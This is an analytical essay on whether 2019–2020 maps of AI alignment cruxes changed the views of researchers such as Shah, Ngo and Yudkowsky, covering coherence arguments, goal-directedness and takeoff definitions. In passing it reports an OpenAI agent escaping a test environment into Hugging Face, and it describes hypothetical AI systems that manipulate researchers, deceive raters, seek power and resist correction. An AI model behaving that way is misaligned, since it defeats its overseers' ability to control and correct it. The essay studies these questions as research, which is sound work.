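# Whether mapping the cruxes of AI alignment in 2019–2020 changed researchers' views

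## The 2019–2020 maps and what would count as a change of view

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people overseeing it intend, or at least to try to. Researchers who work on it mostly agree that it matters, but they disagree about how hard it is, what a dangerous system would look like, how much warning anyone would get and which kinds of research would help. In 2019 and 2020, several of them tried to set out these disagreements systematically and find the beliefs each one depended on. They hoped that people who knew exactly where they differed would argue more productively. The evidence on whether this changed anyone's mind is patchy, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as a change.

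The broadest disagreement was between prosaic alignment and agent foundations. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. Its best-known advocate was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agency and goals are, and was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. As late as January 2021, MIRI described its work on its home page as "foundational mathematical research". People who favour prosaic work think that methods tested on current systems have a worthwhile chance of carrying over to far more capable ones. People who favour foundations doubt that today's methods will scale that far, or think that even if they do, nobody will be able to align the result without a much deeper understanding of intelligence.

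Much of this dispute depends on three narrower questions. The first is how goal-directed AI systems will be, meaning how well they can be described as choosing actions to bring about some outcome. A strongly goal-directed system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, so someone who expects such systems will want something close to a proof of safety before switching one on. The second is how long takeoff will last, meaning the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. People can learn from early failures if takeoff lasts many years, but mostly can't if it lasts weeks. The third is competitiveness, or whether an aligned system costs little enough, compared with an unaligned one, that developers will use it.

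### What a crux is

A crux is a belief such that changing your mind about it would also change your mind about a larger question. This usage comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In CFAR's stock example, Ann thinks middle-school pupils should wear uniforms and Bob thinks they shouldn't. Ann believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and Bob doesn't. If Ann would change her mind about uniforms on learning that they make no such difference, and Bob would change his on learning that they do, the two share a crux. They can then study the effect of uniforms in schools instead of repeating their conclusions.

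CFAR counts finding the shared crux as a victory even before anyone has settled it, because Ann and Bob now agree on what evidence would decide the matter. It also counts it as a success if the disagreement disappears once they define their terms. This sets a fairly low bar for crux-mapping, which means writing down the cruxes behind a disagreement and how they bear on one another. A map could meet that bar without changing anyone's beliefs.

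Most people's reasons are also messier than the definition suggests. CFAR allows for someone who has eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough to support the conclusion. That person could give up two or three of them and still hold the conclusion.

### Three maps

Richard Ngo attended a Future of Life Institute conference on beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was struck by how differently the people there explained their concern. In January 2019 he published *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), which separated six arguments that a person could believe independently of one another.

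The oldest argument, which he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligent system will act as if it were maximising some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), that nobody can write down a function that captures human values, and that the system will improve too quickly for anyone to catch the mistake. The second, which he called the target loading problem, is that even someone who knew exactly what they wanted an AI to do would not know how to make it try to do that. Evolution, for example, selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans want other things. The third, the prosaic alignment problem, is that AIs built without any new insight into intelligence become the dominant economic actors, and the companies or nations that slow down to align theirs lose out to those that don't. The other three are that no human can safely be trusted with absolute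 power, so an AI that faithfully carried out one person's values would not be good enough; that people could misuse even an obedient AI; and that anything with so large an impact deserves study.

Ngo found the length of his own list worrying. More arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but he thought it was a warning sign of motivated thinking when a field kept its conclusion and changed its reasons. More charitably, he added that somebody who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have had four different reasons, some of them silly in hindsight, and still have been right to worry. He proposed more writing to clarify the basic ideas. Because he did not necessarily endorse the six arguments, the post is a much better baseline for which arguments were in circulation in early 2019 than for which of them he believed.

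Seven months later, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew the disagreements as a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Each hypothesis is a question in a box, and arrows show which other hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches the possible answers lead to. Cottier and Shah said they wanted to help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They expected the diagram to reduce confusion and prompt further analysis, but did not promise that it would change anyone's mind.

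An important box, which they labelled "Agentive AGI?", is about whether the first AGI will behave like a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent. They define AGI as a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. The main alternative is comprehensive AI services, in which a broad collection of more specialised systems does the work. Neighbouring boxes cover whether agents have some advantage that would tempt people to build them, whether one integrated system beats a set of modules, and whether agents might arise by accident, for example because training produces a model that is itself an optimiser with its own objective. Two boxes cover discontinuity (sudden, explosive growth in capability) before and after AGI. Two more, "ML scales to AGI?" and "Deep insights needed?", correspond almost exactly to the split between prosaic alignment and agent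 foundations.

A reader can trace a position through the boxes. Someone who expects the first AGI to be an agent, and expects a discontinuity, will see few chances to correct course and so will lean towards near-proof-level assurance and the foundational research that might supply it. Someone who expects neither can be more relaxed about trial and error, and will probably trust corrigible systems more, since these help their overseer and their small flaws tend to get fixed along the way.

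Cottier and Shah wrote that the arrows in their diagram stand for evidence and loose relations, not logical implication. They said they had left out premises that few people in the field dispute and covered only the area that interested them, and they did not think the diagram was nuanced enough to capture everyone's views. A commenter pointed out that they had also left out social questions, such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default. This omission is notable because Shah had argued that researchers would correct safety problems rather than hack around them. Since Cottier and Shah seldom attached names to answers, the diagram is better evidence of what people disagreed about than of who held which view.

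Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, did something more personal. On 19 January 2020 he gave a talk to the effective altruism club at Stanford, having warned that his beliefs had shifted moderately over the past year, and set out the argument that actually persuaded him to work on AI safety. Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarised the case as five cruxes. Shlegeris had put a probability on each, conditional on the ones before it:

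- AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like the present one (95%).
- It could plausibly arrive within about 50 years, and before any other technology that would change the world as much (60%).
- People can do good by thinking ahead about it (70%).
- Developers might use good alignment solutions if they had them (70%).
- His own research was of the useful kind (50%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 14%. He noted that this was somewhat lower than his real enthusiasm for his work. The numbers are rough, but they make his talk the easiest of the three maps to check against later statements.

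| Question | Ngo | Cottier and Shah | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Part of the argument about maximisers | "Agentive AGI?" and the boxes around it | Not one of the five cruxes |
| Takeoff | Also part of the argument about maximisers | Discontinuity to AGI and from AGI | Not one of the five; it came up in questions about Christiano |
| Competitiveness | Part of the prosaic alignment argument | No box of its own; closest are "Incentive for agentive AGI?" and "Modularity over integration?" | The crux about developers using alignment solutions |

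Ngo, Cottier and Shah, and Shlegeris asked slightly different questions about competitiveness, so a researcher could revise one answer and keep the other two. Ngo asked whether careful companies and countries lose to careless ones. Cottier and Shah asked whether agents outperform safer kinds of system, which matters for competitiveness only if the safer kinds are the ones people know how to align. Shlegeris asked about price. If an aligned AI cost only 10% more and the reasons it was safe took a day to understand, he thought it more than 50% likely that developers would use it. He was far more worried about a case where the unaligned system costs $10 billion and the aligned one $100 billion, and he thought the most likely problem was a delay of something like three years.

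### The 2021 MIRI conversations

The richest source of later statements is a set of chat logs totalling almost 200,000 words. Between September and November 2021, MIRI's researchers held long text conversations with people from other organisations on Discord, a chat service. MIRI posted the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), on 15 November, and the last ones came out on 28 February, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). According to the preface to the first log, the editors fixed typos and confusing sentences, reordered some messages and cut nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred to stay anonymous.

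MIRI's index divides the conversations into three parts. In the first, Ngo and Yudkowsky argue about how hard alignment is, with Nate Soares moderating. Much of their discussion concerns pivotal acts, which are single large actions, taken with an early advanced AI, that prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic one. In the second, Christiano and Yudkowsky debate takeoff, joined by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the third, Ngo and Christiano return, and Shah and Yudkowsky have a long exchange. Beth Barnes, Rob Bensinger, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn also took part in the conversations. A public question-and-answer session followed in March 2022.

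Seven people left enough of a record, before and after, to be worth following:

- Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) recounts. He left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI throughout.
- Nate Soares ran MIRI.
- Rohin Shah was finishing a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and in July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that he was going to DeepMind.
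- Richard Ngo was a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team and then began a PhD at Cambridge, which he dropped in 2021 for a job at OpenAI, according to the introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.
- Buck Shlegeris split his time at MIRI between technical work and recruitment. By February 2022, when he appeared on the podcast episode *AI Safety with Buck Shlegeris* (2022), he was chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.
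- Evan Hubinger was an intern at OpenAI, working with Christiano among others, and moved to MIRI in late 2019.

Neither Shlegeris nor Hubinger is among the named participants in the conversations, so their later statements have to come from elsewhere.

### Attributing a change

Suppose one of these people wrote one thing in 2019 and something else in 2021. We could credit a map with the difference only if we had a dated statement from before the map, a comparable statement from after it, a real difference in belief between the two, and some reason to think the mapping caused that change rather than new AI results, a new job or private conversations.

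Statements from different years are hard to compare because people say different things to different listeners. Yudkowsky asked readers of the first log not to report that his "main" idea was such-and-such, since what he says in a conversation depends heavily on what the other person finds hard to accept. If he dwells on a point in 2021 that he barely mentioned in 2018, the reason may just be that he was talking to someone else.

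New AI results are a serious rival explanation for any change of view. In 2020, after all three maps and before the conversations, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more versatile than its predecessors. Yudkowsky used it as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson's view of AI, which he thought had not allowed for that kind of generalisation across tasks. Ngo agreed, but he also took it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. If Ngo's views on goal-directedness changed between 2019 and 2021, GPT-3 is at least as plausible a cause as any of the maps.

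Job changes can mislead as evidence of a change of view. Someone may move because they changed their mind, change their mind after a year among new colleagues, or do neither. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger (2019) said that leaving OpenAI for an organisation with a rather different outlook reflected no substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety. He chose MIRI because it was the easiest place to continue his research. He said much the same when he left MIRI three years later, in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023).

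When the statements differ, they could reflect several kinds of change. The largest is a changed conclusion, as when a researcher who thought prosaic alignment was hopeless comes to think it can work, or the reverse.

A lesser change is a changed crux, where a supporting belief changes but the conclusion doesn't. On the strict definition this should not happen, but it does, because people have several reasons for what they think, or because their confidence in a crux only falls from 80% to 60%. Shah and Shlegeris described an example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few intuitive axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Shah and Shlegeris had both once inferred from this theorem that advanced AI would seek power. But if a utility function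 can score entire histories of the universe, then any behaviour maximises some utility function, even a robot's twitching. The theorem therefore implies nothing about power-seeking without further assumptions about which utility functions an AI is likely to have. Both said they had been wrong to accept the argument, and both still thought that the early case for AI risk was right in spirit. The maps can't have caused Shah's change, since Ngo was already listing him among the critics of the argument in January 2019.

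A clarification gives a clearer account of what someone already believed, without changing the belief. Shah's summary of the Stanford talk led to a small clarification of Shlegeris's view. In his draft, Shah described the crux about thinking ahead as the claim that people both can and need to do it. Shlegeris replied that he had said only that they can, and that doing so was potentially valuable even if others might sort the problem out later.

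A clarification can easily be mistaken for an update, which is a change in what someone believes or how confident they are. Cottier and Shah remarked that published work had not clearly distinguished a discontinuity on the way to AGI from one after it. A researcher who predicted "a discontinuity" in 2018, and after reading the diagram predicted one only after AGI, might have changed their mind or might have meant that all along. Unless the earlier text is specific enough to rule out the second possibility, it is safer to treat the difference as a clarification.

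The remaining outcome is no change, which also requires a statement from the researcher, because silence isn't good evidence that a view stayed the same. Hubinger's two posts about his jobs are good evidence that his views didn't change, at least over those moves.

Even a well-documented change of view doesn't show what the person would have believed without the maps. Nobody kept a comparison group of alignment researchers from seeing them, and the people who drew them were already talking to one another. Ngo thanked Shah for feedback on his post, and Cottier and Shah thanked Ngo for feedback on theirs. Field-wide trends don't settle the question either. Cottier and Shah noted that the share of the community expecting a discontinuity had apparently fallen a good deal in the preceding few years, and they named the writing of Christiano and of Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts,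 as a key influence. But they couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their minds, writing "beliefs changing or new people, it's unclear".

People who publish their views on these questions are also an unrepresentative sample. They have usually thought about the subject for years, so they already know many arguments that are new to most readers, and they have taken public positions, which are harder to reverse. But readers of the forums where they write tend to admire people who admit mistakes, so some may advertise fairly small updates. Much of what changes their minds probably happens out of public view. One reader welcomed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* as the kind of discussion that normally takes place in private, and Shlegeris told his Stanford audience that he often asked Christiano what he thought. Newcomers and students may well have learned the most from the maps, but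 few of them had written anything beforehand to compare with. A search through published statements will miss them, so it will tend to understate the maps' effect on the field, even if it is accurate about the seven researchers.

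## Goal-directedness: statements before and after compared

The argument over goal-directedness began with mathematics about consistent choices. In 2018, Rohin Shah wrote about what he thought the mathematics failed to show. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky also recorded dated positions on the same point, so the later statements of all three can be compared with fairly definite earlier ones.

### From consistent choices to utility functions

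Suppose a traveller would rather be in San Francisco than San Jose, rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, and rather be in San Jose than Berkeley. If she will pay $20 for a taxi each time, she can take three rides and end up where she started, $60 poorer. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses taxi rides of this kind to introduce coherence arguments. The general claim is that someone whose choices are inconsistent will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

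The traveller can protect herself by ranking the cities in any order and sticking to it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings. He argues that logic alone can't show that pineapple tastes better than mushroom, only that people shouldn't pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with the topping they started with.

Once outcomes are uncertain, she needs more than a ranking, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about expected utility applies. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If Berkeley is worth 10 to her, San Francisco 6 and San Jose 0, she will choose San Francisco over a coin flip between the other two, which is worth 5. She will take the gamble if the chance of Berkeley rises to 70%, because it is then worth 7.

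The argument about AI applies this to a system much smarter than the people watching it. If they could spot a way to exploit the system, it could presumably spot it too and fix it, unless the fix wasn't worthwhile. So the system should look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. Many alignment researchers thought a maximiser would be dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach if you have more resources and nobody can switch you off. Even a slightly wrong utility function might then lead to catastrophe.

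### Shah's objection

Shah's objection that every behaviour fits some utility function rests on a simple construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which he published in late 2018. The utility function gives the system 1 point each time it does what its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points each time it does anything else. The system's actual behaviour therefore gets the highest possible score.

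For example, a robot that can either twitch or stay still might always twitch. Over three time steps, it could behave in eight ways. If each twitch earns 1 point, twitching every time scores 3, and the other seven ways score 2 or less. The robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, and nobody can pump money out of it, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah's other examples were an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A" and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy.

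The construction needs one correction. It should award nothing after the robot first departs from the policy, because otherwise constant twitching may not be optimal. Suppose that twitching three times in a row breaks the motor, but one early pause would let the robot run for ten steps. Pausing once would then earn 9 points instead of 3. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out this kind of problem to Shah, who agreed and said that he had been assuming the process never ends.

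The repair also clarifies the difference that matters for AI risk, which is whether a system uses its utility function to choose what to do. A system that chose its actions in order to twitch as often as possible might look after its motor, acquire spare parts and resist anyone who tried to unplug it. Motor controls wired to a random number generator would do none of this, although they also maximise a utility function.

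Assigning utility to entire histories can also make the traveller's behaviour rational. If she values the history in which she rides round the Bay Area all day, she has lost nothing by her own standards. Her behaviour would be a mistake if utility could depend only on which city she was in and how much money she had left. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would take this restricted form. Someone would have to argue for it, perhaps from what people are likely to build.

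He agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but he thought this was a fact about people and had nothing to do with the theorem. In a later exchange, he also accepted that the theorem has content if one knows what a system would do in situations that never arise. He didn't think this rescued the argument for AI risk.

### Attempts to supply the missing premise

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gave the most natural reply to Shah, which is that coherence might rule nothing out and still make goal-directed systems more likely. Shah's title originally used "imply" and now uses "entail", which limits his claim to strict logical consequence and leaves room for hers.

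Others tried to derive the premise from the limits of real machines. A policy made up of a random choice for each possible history would need a look-up table larger than the physical universe, so nobody will build most of the strange agents that the theorem permits. Shah broadly agreed, but pointed out that the twitching robot is very easy to build. Alex Turner proved that, for most randomly drawn reward functions, the best policy for an agent that cares enough about the distant future steers towards states that keep more options open. The twitching robot is unusual in this precise sense. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI systems whose developers choose the rewards, as Turner acknowledged, although he didn't think this mattered much.

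The mathematics remained in dispute. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) went further than Shah had, denying that any theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. An answer in the forum thread *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024) set out what the classic theorems do establish, but its writer warned at the start that their own understanding had changed over time and would probably change again.

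By 2026 the stronger case for goal-directedness came from how developers train AI. After an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*), a critic returned to Shah's post. The critic argued that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, grades systems on outcomes and would eliminate any preference for running in circles. Another commenter replied that this was a good argument and supplied exactly the extra premise Shah had asked for. That seems right. The critic had a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it concerned training, and Shah had never denied that such reasons might exist.

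### Shah: an update before the 2021 conversations

On 6 November 2021, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft newsletter summary of their debate. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* covers the draft, Yudkowsky's objections to it, and then Shah and Yudkowsky's own disagreement. Shah began the opinion section at the end of the draft by declaring his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger. Consequentialism here means searching over possible futures and picking actions for their results, which is a claim about how minds work, not about ethics. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require this kind of reasoning, and that people will end up building AI systems that produce such plans.

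This is compatible with his 2018 claim, though the title of the 2018 post makes it look like a reversal. In 2018 he denied that mathematics alone lets one infer goals from intelligence. In 2021 he accepted an argument about what difficult tasks require, namely that a plan to change the world will fail unless something has forecast the obstacles and found ways around them. Someone can consistently hold that the theorem proves nothing about power-seeking and that useful AI will probably plan in a dangerous way.

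Shah had said nearly this two years earlier. When readers of the forum LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2018 around the turn of 2020, Shah reviewed his own. He still thought the argument was sound, and he also wrote that people were likely to build goal-directed agents and that the theorem merely describes how such an agent should think. The conversations of 2021 therefore explain little of his "violent agreement".

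Shah did, however, change his mind about how likely powerful AI systems were to be goal-directed. One reviewer took him to be saying that the best way to solve alignment was to avoid goal-directed AI altogether. Shah replied that he might have believed this when he wrote the post, although he didn't think so, but that he "certainly" didn't believe it now. At the time, he had expected that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning would not produce AGI. He had since come to think it had more of a chance, which, he said, "updated me towards powerful AI systems being goal-directed".

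This counts as an update because Shah named the belief that changed, the direction and the cause. It came after the diagram he drew with Ben Cottier in August 2019, which had boxes for whether machine learning scales to AGI and whether AGI will be an agent. Changing one answer because of the other is the kind of reasoning the diagram was meant to support. But Shah attributed the change to the prospects of deep reinforcement learning and didn't mention the diagram. He was also unsure what he had believed a year earlier, which shows the risk of relying on people's memory of their old views.

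In November 2021 he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and he listed three disagreements that he thought explained the gap:

- **How capable AI must be before the problem kills everyone.** Many approaches don't solve alignment but do raise this level. If a system only states plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for those people to see where it leads. Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that such measures would hold until someone could carry out a pivotal act.
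- **What the reasoning is aimed at.** Consequentialist reasoning is frightening only if it serves a bad goal. He gave a non-trivial probability to its serving a good enough one without much alignment effort.
- **Coordination.** He expected people to agree not to do some of the riskiest things.

None of these is about whether powerful AI will be goal-directed. Shah's conversation with Yudkowsky later the same day makes this clearer. Asked for a concrete story, Yudkowsky described a scaled-up version of something like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. It learns to plan from video games, learns to understand people from the text they have put online, and starts manipulating the researchers to get what its training has taught it to seek. Shah doubted that this would happen so quickly but thought it would happen eventually, and said the point didn't seem "particularly cruxy".

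Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about what the system would be trying to do. Shah suggested training an AI on ordinary internet messages, with people rating its replies, and hoping that the good behaviour carried over to more powerful uses. Yudkowsky objected that anything powerful enough to save the world lies far outside the situations in which people can safely rate an AI's behaviour. He expected the system's planning ability to carry over but not its corrigibility (its willingness to accept correction). Shah saw no particular reason for this training to generalise safely, but no strong reason for it to fail either. He said nobody would accept that training a robot to drive only blue cars guarantees that it will be bad at driving red ones.

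Shah also expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to develop gradually into real planning, whereas he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break. This difference bears on whether AI that is still fairly shallow could help with alignment research, a question Shah thought the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate had neglected.

His later work fits the same position. In April 2025 he was lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which plans for AI systems that knowingly cause harm against their developer's intent. It proposes training models not to do this, and monitoring and restricting them in case the training fails. Someone who thought the idea of misaligned goals was confused, or that such goals made disaster nearly certain, would have little reason to add the monitoring and restrictions.

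### Ngo: the same doubt, and a more concrete story

In February 2019, three weeks after his list of six arguments for AI safety, Ngo wrote a long post on the dispute. He concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it out to be.

In September 2020, Ngo proposed a replacement for the utility-function picture in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a series of essays that treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. A highly agentic system understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about large and distant effects, acts as a unified whole and adapts when circumstances change. Depending on its training, a system could score high on some of these dimensions and low on others. A question-answering system, for example, might understand a great deal about the world without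 aiming to change it. Judging plans by their outcomes, which Ngo too called consequentialism, was therefore one of several dimensions of agency.

Yudkowsky used the word for something much more basic. In his view, consequentialism is what makes any mind good at difficult tasks, so removing it would also remove the mind's usefulness. Nate Soares illustrated this in the 2021 debate with a plan to send a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A mind that is good at dealing with fog will also notice that it helps to stop people from filling the room with fog. It doesn't need a separate wish to interfere with people, because interfering is part of making the plan work.

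Ngo's main complaint was that he couldn't tell whether this idea was precise enough to predict anything. Yudkowsky had told him that this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity made bold predictions, such as the existence of Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory or calculus to lead to a discovery of that kind. Yudkowsky thought the sensible question was how anyone knows that real systems come close to the abstraction.

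Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction, which was in Yudkowsky's head but not his own, made sense. When Yudkowsky said that his theory of consequentialism predicted something, Ngo felt much as he would if George Soros told him that the same thing followed from "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how markets and beliefs affect each other. Ngo thought a full explanation would have been best. Since that was difficult, he had asked for impressive predictions made in advance, for the same reason people ask for bets, to distinguish a real forecast from a story made up afterwards. He thought calculus was a poor comparison because its application to the planets is so clearly defined that it leaves little room for confusion. He considered evolution a closer comparison, since people do make mistakes when they extend it to culture.

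Ngo had a reasonable point, although advance predictions would have been an imperfect test. Yudkowsky's claim was mainly about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2021, and a correct abstraction might have predicted little about weaker ones. But this also means that Ngo had no independent way to check the claim. He clearly gave up only the word "powerful" as a description of what he wanted from a theory. This clarified his position, and he thought his earlier comment, which hadn't used the word, was better anyway.

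Ngo wrote down his view in September 2021. Shah's November draft attributed four hopes to him: that fairly narrow AI could help save the world, perhaps by doing alignment research; that a general system might state plans without executing them; that developers could constrain a consequentialist system's reasoning; and that a system might aim at properties of its plans, such as deference to a user, instead of outcomes in the world. Ngo objected to the word "narrow" because he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency. Humans, he noted, are general intelligences but can't individually destroy the world. He also disagreed that narrow systems would be safe because people would refuse to carry out their dangerous plans, since he thought plenty of people would be willing. He still treated agency as a matter of degree, as he had in 2020.

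In August 2022 he published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann co-authored in later versions. The paper starts from a plausible way of training AGI, in which a large neural network first learns to predict data and then learns from human feedback and other rewards. It describes how such a network could learn to deceive the people rating it, form goals that extend well beyond its training tasks, and seek power to achieve them. The paper defines a goal as something a network represents internally and uses to choose what to do. This definition avoids the problem of the twitching robot, which represents no goal.

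The paper is much more specific than the 2020 essays about how dangerous goals might arise. It is less clear whether Ngo had come to think such goals were more likely, because he was already worried about highly agentic AI in 2020 and the two texts don't give probabilities that can be compared. A 2025 revision added recent experimental findings, which strengthened the evidence without changing the basic account.

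Ngo also remained dissatisfied with expected-utility maximisation as a model of agents. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, published in March 2025, he looked for an alternative that treats an agent as something like a coalition of smaller agents, each with its own goals. By then he had been looking for a better account of agency, on and off, for about six years.

### Yudkowsky: a change of wording

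Yudkowsky may never have held the view that Shah refuted. In his more careful formulation, strong optimisation should eliminate any behaviour that is clearly a mistake and easy to avoid, so people shouldn't expect to name in advance a way in which a very capable agent will be incoherent. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim. One of Shah's reviewers read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Shah said he had thought Yudkowsky believed the stronger version, but that it was a common assumption and worth refuting in any case.

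At least one other critic came to read Yudkowsky more charitably. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) criticized his use of coherence arguments as part of its critique of his record. After comments from Shah and another reader, its author wrote that this use could be interpreted more positively, and that he would now add caveats to the example or leave it out. The discussion changed his mind in a small way, about what Yudkowsky had meant rather than how AI will behave.

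By November 2021, Yudkowsky was putting more weight on what training produces. He told Shah that he suspected corrigibility was "anti-natural", partly because MIRI had worked on particular versions of the problem for years and every solution ran against coherence. He described "coherence" as something shared among the many pieces of optimisation that training builds into a system. The taxi-ride argument concerned consistent preferences, which an agent could have while still welcoming correction. Yudkowsky was now talking about which kinds of thinking a training process will find and which will carry over to harder tasks.

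Yudkowsky rejected wording in Shah's draft summary that would suggest a bigger change in his views. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought a plan could be dangerous "even if there was no 'agent' that specifically wanted the goal", although much of Yudkowsky's earlier writing was about agents and their utility functions. Yudkowsky called the idea of there being no such agent confused, and said he would never restate his own opinion that way. If somebody fixated on the word "agent", he would ask them to stop using it and describe the system without it.

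He thought a plan could be dangerous even if the AI never executed it. He argued that if people are going to use an AI's plans to save the world, the plans must be powerful enough to do things no human could check, and having humans carry them out adds little safety. If the plans are too weak for that, the AI is safe but useless. For the same reason, he dismissed the idea of a safely limited system that does decisive alignment research, comparing it to a request for water that isn't wet. So he cared less about whether something counted as an agent than about how much searching had gone into the plan. He may once have thought otherwise, but his earlier statements aren't specific enough to show it.

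Yudkowsky's position had changed little by 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AIs as "wanting" things in the sense that a chess program wants to protect its queen. They argue that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks tends to produce one that behaves as though it wants to succeed, and that it will end up wanting something its developers didn't intend. Will MacAskill and Clara Collier complained in their reviews that the argument was too similar to older versions and took too little account of a decade of progress in deep learning. Their complaint is also decent evidence that Yudkowsky hadn't changed his mind.

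Other researchers continued to disagree with him mainly about what an AI's goals would be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) criticised one of the book's central arguments, saying that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This resembles Shah's second disagreement of 2021, that dangerous reasoning may turn out to be directed at a good enough goal.

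| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, on coherence theorems | 2018: they don't show that an intelligent system has goals | Around the turn of 2020: the argument is still sound | No change |
| Shah, on whether powerful AI will be goal-directed | 2018: people could try to build AI without goals | Around the turn of 2020: goal-directed AI is likely. 2021: "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a danger | Update, mostly before the 2021 conversations; he credited the prospects of deep reinforcement learning |
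| Ngo, on utility maximisation and consequentialism as theories of agency | 2019: Shah is broadly right. 2020: agency has several dimensions | 2021: Yudkowsky's concept may be too vague to predict anything. 2025: still looking for an alternative to utility maximisation | No change in the basic doubt |
| Ngo, on how dangerous goals arise | 2020: it depends on how people train the system | 2022, with later revisions: a detailed account based on deep learning | Clarification; any change in confidence is unclear |
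| Yudkowsky | By 2019: capable agents will show no incoherence that people can predict | 2021: planning ability will generalise and corrigibility won't. 2025: training for success produces systems that behave as if they want things | Clarification; no clear change in belief |

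## Takeoff: statements, forecasts and a bet

Views on takeoff are easier to track over time than views on goal-directedness, because Paul Christiano defined his position in terms of economic growth and people later reported the probability he gave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky put fewer numbers on his view. But he and Christiano argued about takeoff at length in September 2021, and soon afterwards they found a forecast about a mathematics competition on which they disagreed.

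### Two meanings of "fast"

In February 2018, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He meant that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy was growing by 3–4% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be about five times faster than normal growth.

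The growth doesn't have to be steady. Four years of 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% growth would multiply output by 2.05 and count as a slow takeoff. Three years of 4% growth followed by a year of 150% growth would count as fast, because output would more than double over the four years only as a result of doubling within the last one.

Yudkowsky had used "fast" very differently. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he said that a fast increase in capability would take weeks or hours, while Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's kind of takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

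Suppose AI took 18 months to go from modestly helping researchers to outclassing every human expert, and economic growth then immediately became explosive. Christiano would call this fast, because economic output would not first have doubled over four years. Someone who had learned the term from the 2008 debate would probably call it slow. They could agree on everything that was going to happen and still argue about takeoff speed. Their definitions also measure different things, since Christiano's is about economic output and the older one is about what AI can do.

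This caused confusion. One forum user remembered meeting people who preferred Christiano's view because it sounded more sensible than Yudkowsky's, and having to tell them that "slow" meant something like the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. Another recalled being asked, around 2018 or 2019, why they thought fast takeoff was implausible. The second user doubted that an AI would improve itself over days or months before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable, but had no firm opinion about Christiano's version.

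### Yudkowsky's objections to a smooth takeoff

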